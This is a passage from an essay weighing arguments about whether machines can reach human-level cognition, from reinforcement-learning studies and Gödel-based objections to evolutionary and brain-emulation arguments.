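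A system doesn't fall under the narrow claim just because it uses human samples. The learner with the office manual also used stamped forms. But it matters how much the other ingredients add, and researchers can measure this for language models by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did so with several openly available models. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts will probably fail on a single try, but the probability that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent. With a large k, pass@k therefore includes problems that a model solves only occasionally as well as those it solves reliably.

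The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ways to reason.

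*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports this. By training only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, the researchers brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so nearly all the ability must have been in the model already. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) interprets the result the same way.

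*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. When the reasoning must also be correct, the paper finds an advantage for reinforcement learning at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to some of the hardest questions. In this small check, the original model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions from a school-level set.

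The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add something comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on puzzles about replacing strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. If the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*. The harder puzzles needed more steps than the network had room to write. It solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right final letter, it reliably solved such puzzles within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts such as turning *bae* straight into *a*. Whether it found these shortcuts depended on its earlier training.

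AlphaProof shows a similar pattern on real mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with a short search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach this level even with far more search.

These findings may be compatible. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning adds new ability only when the earlier training left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and programming, which the earlier training had covered well. Problems that are too hard give the model no feedback to learn from, like the lock without clicks. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could master every step of a task and still not learn to combine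 them if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start learning.

Human data seem to matter most as a starting point, and how far a system can move beyond them depends on the feedback it gets. If Yue and colleagues are right, models that learned mainly from human text can already solve many hard problems, given enough attempts and a way to check the answers. In mathematics, that counts against the narrow claim, though less than it would if the models could identify their own correct answers.

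## Arguments that no machine can reach human-level cognition

Anyone who defends the broad claim has to rule out every machine people might build, including simulated brains and systems that learn from rewards, check their work with other software or act through a body. The main arguments for the claim don't rely on the Ingenia theorem, which assumes computationalism.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any such system that includes basic arithmetic and write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved this statement, it could also prove that the statement has a proof, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic, and those two results contradict each other. A consistent system, meaning one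 that never proves a contradiction, therefore can't prove the statement. The statement is then true, because it means only that it has no proof in the system.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
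2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement, which is true but which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a person can do and the machine can't.

An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine's assumptions, but the result would be a new machine with a new Gödel statement. A machine programmed to keep adding Gödel statements forever would also have a Gödel statement of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a particular machine, and Lucas then produces the Gödel statement that it cannot prove.

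The usual reply disputes the third step. Gödel proved that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and a reasonably strong system can prove that conditional about itself. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. People may have good outside reasons to trust a simple system, but this one is supposed to describe everything the person can work out in mathematics, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent, with no outside position from which to check it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that Hilary Putnam and Hartley Rogers raised this problem before Lucas published his paper.

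People may also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. Lucas answers that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. He adds that in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, and people don't believe every statement. But a person may never notice a contradiction, or may reason in a way that stops it from spreading to other beliefs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

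The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. Even a person who knew she was consistent would still need to know which formal system described her before she could write down her own Gödel statement, and that system might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help her. But the system that describes her and her helpers together may be even more complicated.

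C. H. Whiteley replied in 1962 with one sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. If this inability doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers, it is hard to see why a similar one should show that a machine is less intelligent than a person.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a revised version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound too. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove it, although by assumption F′ captures everything I can work out. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures my reasoning.

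The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that I know I am sound, and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, Penrose's contradiction doesn't show that the mind isn't a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map. Nobody found the mistake in it until 1890. Penrose separates such mistakes, which mathematicians can correct, from truths that they recognise as "unassailable". McDermott finds this distinction vague, and with reason, since Kempe's proof looked as good as a correct one for eleven years.

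Krajewski argues in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020) that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine. In 1951, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, and his theorem doesn't establish which is true.

Even if Lucas were right, a machine could still be an AGI. He calls the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also accepts that engineers may one day build machines that reproduce any particular mind-like behaviour and outperform people in nearly every respect. Most people have never worked out a Gödel statement, so a machine that lacked only this ability would still be well within the human range. The argument also depends on the machine being consistent. A language model that sometimes asserts falsehoods,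 as people do, can assert a Gödel statement as well.

Penrose thinks the non-computable processes are quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Stanley Klein objects that the brain is too warm for such effects to last, and that Penrose himself accepts that neurons fire classically. But if Penrose is right, engineers might be able to build a device that uses the same physics.

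### Brains as systems that nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue, without relying on Gödel, that AGI is impossible because human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and mathematics can't model such systems in a form that a computer could run. The core argument is unchanged from the 2022 edition. As Rapaport reconstructs it, the argument has a third premise, that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software.

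They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as computers, whose behaviour people can predict almost exactly. One mark of a complex system is that it is non-ergodic, which means that averages do not show what happens in an individual case. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50 percent when a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40 percent when it lands tails. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 percent per toss and reaches about 130 times the starting amount after 100 tosses. But a typical gambler wins half of those tosses and is left with about half a percent of her starting money.

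This example also shows that a non-ergodic system can be easy to model. Any computer can simulate a gambler, even though nobody can predict a particular gambler's results. So Landgrebe and Smith have to show that the brain is hard to model for some other reason.

Rapaport separates two readings of their claim about mathematics:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method that can model complex systems.
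- There can't be such a method.

The argument depends on the second reading, but Rapaport finds evidence in the book only for the first. For the second, the book cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and the size of the discovery required. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says this discovery would have to be more significant than the invention of the calculus, adding, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton could have argued the same way that nobody would ever understand motion. Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop is different, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a method exists.

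Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. That definition makes the claim about mathematics true automatically, so the argument depends entirely on the claim that the brain is a complex system. The argument also requires cognition itself, not just the brain as a whole, to be complex in this sense, since an engineer who wants a machine to solve equations doesn't need to model how the brain regulates the heartbeat.

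Rapaport's main objection is to the premise about emulation. A model always leaves something out, which is partly why it is useful. A hot-air balloon pilot would gain nothing from a description of every atom of gas. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

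Landgrebe and Smith have answered that they never asked for a perfect copy of the brain. They argue that nobody can model it at any useful level of accuracy, or even explain how a foraging parrot deals with a situation it has never met. They say that mathematics describes regularities and that these systems are irregular. When Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, they replied that there is a lot of it in the blood vessels supplying the brain. That may be true, but the details of blood flow may matter no more to a person's reasoning than the air moving around a computer's fan matters to its calculations.

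Their argument about the growth of errors is better. In the book they say that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". In a standard example, two people each start with a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. If one starts with 0.3 and the other with 0.300001, the difference between their numbers roughly doubles at each step, and after about twenty steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Yet in the long run, about half the numbers in each sequence will typically be below 0.5.

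A simulation of a particular woman's brain would likewise soon have different thoughts from hers. But a car horn outside would also have changed her thoughts, without making her any less intelligent. People keep their abilities through many small disturbances like this, so those abilities can't depend on getting every detail right. A simulation could therefore have her abilities even if it failed to predict what she does next week. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that an inaccurate model would lose the abilities too, and a bad enough model would. But their mathematics doesn't establish how accurate the model has to be, so that has to be found by experiment.

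They also hold that engineers need a model that predicts whether a device will meet its requirements. Yet they acknowledge that no mathematical model describes how a tyre slows a car by friction, and manufacturers still make good tyres by testing them. Machine learning works similarly. Nobody has equations for English, but engineers can train a network on it and test what the network writes.

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that this could extend to conversation, because the number of possible conversations soon exceeds the number of stars in the galaxy, and nobody could collect enough examples. But chess also has a vast number of possible games, with more than two trillion ways to play the first nine moves (counting each player's turn as one move), and AlphaZero plays far better than any person. The comparison shows that the number of possibilities isn't the obstacle, though it doesn't prove that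 a machine can learn to converse, because conversation lacks the fixed rules of chess.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith extend their argument to artificial life. They argue that to build a living thing, engineers would have to model all the parts that keep it alive, which are complex systems too. But brewers grew yeast for thousands of years without a model of a cell. If biologists one day grew something with human abilities from living tissue, Landgrebe and Smith might answer that it wasn't a machine, since they define machines as logic systems that people have planned. The broad claim would then hold, but only because of that definition.

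### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build their case against AGI on such examples. They call the opportunities and obstacles that a creature's surroundings offer it "affordances", a term from the psychologist James Gibson, and argue as follows:

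1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. For instance, knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell you that it can crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its designers defined, and with what follows from them.
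4. So an algorithm can't find a truly new use, and no system that only runs algorithms can be an AGI.

They apply this to robots too. In their example, a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that these properties matter and the block's position doesn't. If opening the coconut takes several such steps, and none of them brings a visible improvement, the robot can succeed only by luck. If the programmers told it in advance that hard, sharp things break coconuts, it hasn't discovered anything.

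The third step is the weak one. A robot can find a use for an object without having a list of uses. If Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicted the results of a robot arm's movements much better than it does now, and its goal photograph showed an open coconut, the robot could end up hitting the coconut against the engine block, even though nobody had classed the block as a tool. The designers fixed what the robot's camera can record and how its arm can move, but this doesn't restrict it to uses listed in advance, just as a fixed alphabet doesn't restrict a writer to the words in a dictionary.

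Roli and colleagues would call this recombination, which they contrast with true novelty. They answer a similar objection about chess programs by saying that a program's surprising moves still follow from its rules and inputs. But a person also has a fixed set of muscles and sense organs. If the laws of physics governing her body are computable, her next idea in principle follows from her state and surroundings in the same sense, apart from chance. To establish a difference, Roli and colleagues would have to identify a process in organisms that no computer can simulate. It isn't enough that nobody can list an organism's future actions, because nobody can list what a large learning program will produce either.

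The coconut example raises a real search problem because, like the lock with no clicks, the task gives the robot no sign that it is getting closer. People usually solve such problems because they already know a great deal, much of it learned from other people. A robot that had learned from text and video how people open nuts with stones would be in a similar position. Denying that its solution was a discovery would mean denying the same of much human ingenuity.

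Roli and colleagues also argue that nothing matters to an algorithm. An organism continually rebuilds itself from its own parts, an arrangement biologists call organizational closure (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026, *Genealogies of organizational closure*). It can die, so some things are good or bad for it, and Roli and colleagues argue that goals come from this. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

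Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, so none of its actions arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that this history is just memory, and that language models have it in their trained parameters and in the text they are working on. Two copies of a program with different histories can respond differently to the same question, so the reply answers the point about inputs. But it leaves the point about self-maintenance unanswered, because a language model does nothing to keep itself in existence.

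Nobody has shown that a machine must maintain itself, or want anything, to do what people can do. An assistant that carried out any task a person set for it would handle the human range of tasks without having chosen any of them. Roli and colleagues include setting one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence, so they would not count such an assistant as an AGI. They accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities". They also admit that their argument might have no practical importance if nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation from a real agent, though they think it would still explain more.

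Their conclusion covers only algorithms. When they consider future technology, they suggest that robots made from biological cells might escape the limits they describe.

### What Dreyfus ruled out

Roli and colleagues trace part of their argument to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from 1965 onwards, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The programs of the time represented facts as symbols and applied rules to them. Dreyfus denied that people handle everyday situations this way.

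Dreyfus argued that rules are only a help for beginners, and that experts don't follow a faster, unconscious version of them. A learner driver may change gear at the speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and usually can't state a rule. Rules also need interpretation. "Keep your distance" applies differently in a traffic jam, and a further rule about traffic jams would have exceptions of its own. A program with a million facts also has to work out which of them matter now, and if it consults more rules to do so, the problem starts again. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some things stand out.

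The long struggle of projects such as Cyc to write down common sense suggests that Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from hand-written rules. The best reply on behalf of AI is that a computer can follow rules at one level without following them at another. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers by exact rules, but it may contain no rule about traffic jams. It can learn from examples to respond to the whole situation, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of an expert than the programs he attacked were.

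Dreyfus saw this, and he was more sympathetic to neural networks than to symbolic programs. But in the 1992 edition of his book, he raised a different doubt about them. Many generalisations fit the same examples, and he argued that a network would choose the ones people choose only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body. This claim about inductive bias bears more on whether a machine will be human-like than on whether it will be human-level.

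Dreyfus's position is narrower than the claim that AGI is impossible. He rejected the idea that a disembodied program could reach human intelligence by applying rules to facts, and he gave reasons to doubt that a network without a human-like body would learn what people learn. But he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an embodied artificial agent from components enough like those of a human being. He later criticised robotics researchers too, arguing that a robot would require a body, needs and culture very like ours. That requirement would make the task extremely difficult, but not impossible.

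### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room often appears alongside these arguments, but it concerns whether a computer understands, not how well it can perform. In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle says he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing he doesn't do, so it wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running the program.

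Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, book and room. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, and still not understand a word. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the two claims about AGI don't depend on who is right. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so his argument can't be evidence that no program could converse at a human level.

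The Chinese room argument doesn't support the narrow claim either, because Searle doesn't say where the rules in the rule book came from. Somebody might have learned them from samples of Chinese conversation or worked them out from a theory of language. The room also never gives a bad answer like the one Bender and Koller's octopus gives when the bear attacks.

The phrase "strong AI" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Searle uses it for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for the view that people could, in principle, build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. Someone who reads that Searle refuted strong AI may therefore mistakenly think he argued against AGI. Searle didn't deny that machines can think. In a passage that Rapaport quotes against Landgrebe and Smith, he held that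 brains are machines. He also held that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

### Which routes each argument excludes

The table shows what each argument would rule out if all its premises were true. Brain emulation here means simulating a brain on a computer, and an artificial organism is a living thing that people have built or grown, such as a robot made of cells. The entries for Lucas concern a machine that can do everything a mind can do, which is more than an AGI has to do. The entries for Roli and colleagues concern a system that sets its own goals. Roli and colleagues don't discuss brain emulation in particular, but their argument applies to it because it would be an algorithm.

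| Argument | Learning from samples | Hybrids | Embodied systems | Brain emulation | Artificial organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Open, if no formal system describes them |
| Penrose | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, if an ordinary computer controls them | Excluded | Open |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, if engineers design them |
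| Roli and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, if algorithms control them | Excluded | Open |
| Dreyfus | Doubtful without a human-like body | Doubtful without a human-like body | Open | Open in principle | Open |
| Searle, on performance | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

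## What the existence of human brains shows

The most common reply to the broad claim is that human-level cognition already exists. Brains are physical, and physical processes produced them, so a machine should be able to do what they do.

If brains work by physical processes alone, their existence shows that nothing in logic or physics prevents matter from thinking at human level. But having a child, which produces a human-level mind, does not count as building AGI. Many defenders of the broad claim accept that brains are physical but deny that people can build a machine to match one.

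Something can also be possible without being feasible. It is feasible if people could do it with the time, money and knowledge they can get. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can run for billions of years, but the sun has about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth, and its gravity holds the fuel together. Engineers who want a fusion power station need another method, and the sun doesn't show that there is an affordable one.

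### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the steps between the existence of brains and human-level AI. One of his arguments is about emulating a brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So unless something stops people from using this capacity, there will be human-level AI before long.

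He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws, like any other organ of the body. Emulating it means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Possible obstacles include disasters and a decision not to go ahead.

Anyone who holds the broad claim has to reject a premise. Chalmers says which premise Lucas, Penrose, Dreyfus, Searle, dualists and the philosopher Ned Block each reject. Block's objection resembles Searle's. The table adds Landgrebe and Smith, and Roli and colleagues, whose arguments commit them to rejecting the second premise.

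| Argument | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 1 | A mind can recognise truths that no machine can prove |
| Strong dualism | 1 | Something nonphysical helps to control behaviour |
| Penrose | 2, for computers | The brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate |
| Dreyfus | 2, for programs that apply rules to symbols | People don't handle everyday life by following rules |
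| Landgrebe and Smith | 2 | Nobody can model a system as complex as the brain |
| Roli and colleagues | 2 | Organisms find new uses for things, which no algorithm can do |
| Searle and Block | 3 | The emulation might have no mind, however it behaved |

Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer program and could use the same physical processes as the brain. He sets aside Searle's and Block's objections because he measures intelligence only by behaviour. He thinks dualism may be the most important objection left. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

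None of this answers Landgrebe and Smith. Chalmers supports the second premise partly by saying that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, which is a claim about what is possible. Nobody expects to simulate every particle in a brain, so emulation is feasible only if a coarser description preserves a person's abilities and people can obtain that description. Landgrebe and Smith deny that people can obtain it.

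The argument from evolution is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So unless something stops them, they will.

Evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than it did. But evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who thinks human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke must reject the first premise. Landgrebe and Smith can still reject the second, because they think engineers, unlike evolution, need a model of what they are building.

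### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy uses the existence of people against arguments from intractability. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. The Earth is a physical system that produced such organisms, so he concludes that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. Some experts doubt that P ≠ NP, and he finds their view much easier to believe than the unlikely event. A sceptic who assumes that P ≠ NP may therefore be begging the question.

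Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been a blind guess at a string of bits, even 10⁴⁰ guesses would have been enough to find a particular string of only about 133 bits, and the human genome has about six billion bits. Evolution therefore can't have worked by blind guessing. Natural selection keeps partial successes, much as someone opening a lock that clicks at each correct digit can keep that digit and move on to the next.

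But there are more than two options. A general problem can be intractable even if one instance of it is easy, as Guerzhoy himself argues against van Rooij and colleagues. Perhaps P ≠ NP, producing such organisms is intractable in general, and the Earth was one of the easy cases. To exclude this possibility, "intractable" would have to mean hard under the conditions that held on Earth. Guerzhoy also doesn't define the problem's size, so it isn't clear what the event's probability is supposed to be exponential in.

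Evolution also had no fixed target. Natural selection favoured whatever survived and reproduced, and the human mind is one of many possible results. Similarly, a pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, so any particular order is extremely improbable, but every shuffle produces one. Even if the human mind was exponentially unlikely to evolve, its appearance would be surprising only if human-level cognition of any kind were that rare among the possible results.

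The dilemma works best against someone who thinks that no physical process could tractably produce a human-level mind. Van Rooij and colleagues come close to this view when they write, without mentioning samples, that remaking human minds is intractable. But the dilemma doesn't affect their theorem or the narrow claim. Human brains could not have evolved through learning from samples of human behaviour, because there were no humans yet. Selection acted on whole organisms in the world, which provided feedback that Dr. Ingenia doesn't get.

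A child comes closer to a counterexample to the narrow claim, since she learns a great deal by watching and listening to people. But she also tries things and sees what happens, and she starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Her success doesn't show that a machine without these advantages could learn the same things from samples alone.

### Whether evolution escapes intractability

Some psychologists also rely on evolution to explain how a hard problem was solved. Working out the best action in every situation is intractable, so they propose that people think in ways that require less computation. On one theory, people make the best use of limited computing power. On another, they use simple rules of thumb, and on a third, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. In all three, evolution fits these methods to the world.

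Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They describe evolution's task as a search for a way of choosing actions, C, that does well enough on average:

(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(s), s) ≥ v_min

S is the set of situations a creature may face. The value, from 0 to 1, of what C does in situation s is m(C(s), s), and the formula averages these values over S. The threshold v_min can be low, so the problem covers creatures that merely get by. The full version also allows for imperfect perception and the resources that thinking uses. The search may consider only the kinds of C that a given theory of the mind permits.

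Rich and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard for all three theories. The clerk with the form helps show why. In their model, a rule of thumb uses very little of the available information, just as she uses only ten of the 1,000 boxes. Such a rule is quick to follow, but something has to find the right ten boxes first. Their proof uses a different puzzle, which is to choose teams from a list of possible teams of three so that everybody is in exactly one.

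A creature that always worked out the best action would be easy to evolve in this sense, because the program it needs is short and so easy to find. The program would try every combination of actions and situations, which would make it far too slow to use.

Rich and colleagues argue that the limit applies to evolution, including cultural evolution, even if evolution is random and has no goal, because random search can't do more than tractable computation can. Their argument relies on an assumption like the one behind the Ingenia theorem, that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems easy.

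Their result means that no process can reliably adapt creatures of these kinds to every possible world. Evolution only had to work in this one, and most of the species it produced have died out. Rich and colleagues mention research suggesting that the world must be "friendly" in some way, so that the tasks creatures face tend to be ones they can solve. They also think it likely that evolution did only part of the adapting and that brains adjust their own methods. They admit that this isn't yet an explanation.

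A friendly world would resolve Guerzhoy's dilemma without requiring P = NP or extraordinary luck. It would also be mildly encouraging for engineers, who work in the same world. But conditions that let a search succeed over billions of years may not help anyone who needs a result within a century.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom point out that any civilisation that evolved will find that evolution managed to produce it, whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. It can't learn the odds from this, just as one can't learn the odds of a lottery by asking only winners whether they won. If the universe is large enough, such intelligence will evolve somewhere even if it is exponentially unlikely, and anyone who wonders about the odds will live in a place where it did. Guerzhoy mentions this possibility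 in passing.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Evolution succeeded for every member of that group, so we can't infer from its success in our case whether intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours theories that imply many observers, as the theory that intelligence evolves easily does.

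Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss that decides whether ten or a thousand people exist, each alone in a room. If you wake up in one of the rooms, the first assumption alone makes ten and a thousand equally likely, but adding the second makes a thousand people 100 times as likely as ten. Applied to evolution, the second assumption makes the easy scenario 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Some philosophers see this as a reason to reject the second assumption.

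The history of evolution gives some evidence about whether human intelligence depended on luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows make tools too, and a captive crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution can evidently produce such abilities by more than one path. But no other living species has reached human-level cognition. All these animals also inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the lucky step may have come before their lineages separated.

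The timing of evolution limits how many such steps there can have been. Suppose intelligence required *n* steps in a row, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *f*ⁿ. On Earth, people appeared after roughly 80 percent of that period. If there were seven steps, about 21 percent of the successful planets would finish as early as Earth did, compared with about one in 70,000 if there were 50.

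So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the model implies that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A single step could still be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. But if that step was the origin of life, for instance, engineers don't have to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolution of human intelligence should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

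Shulman and Bostrom also estimate the computing power needed to repeat evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all the animals alive at any one time at about 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons for a billion years of evolution, within a single year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could take shortcuts, since they don't need to evolve digestion or immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

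### Copying a brain

Brain emulation avoids both evolution's search and Dr. Ingenia's. An engineer measures the mechanism that produces human behaviour and copies it, instead of inferring it from the behaviour.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation much as Rapaport does, but adds that an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes only at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the author's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine its author's brain.

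This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could reconstruct a particular person from a diary, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines can learn human-level abilities from text, because a system that makes up the diarist's childhood may still reason as well as the diarist did.

To emulate a brain, researchers would first record its activity while the animal is alive. After its death they would cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron to produce a wiring map, or connectome. They would then build a computer model from the map and adjust it until it matched the recordings. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The table shows how far the rest of the work has got:

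| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
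| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Very large test runs without a real wiring map |

Most of the 2026 news about mapping and emulating brains has been about flies. In March, Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. Its video shows the fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from research published in 2024, and that Eon had not released the connection to the body, which was the new part. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, made with the Janelia research campus and others.

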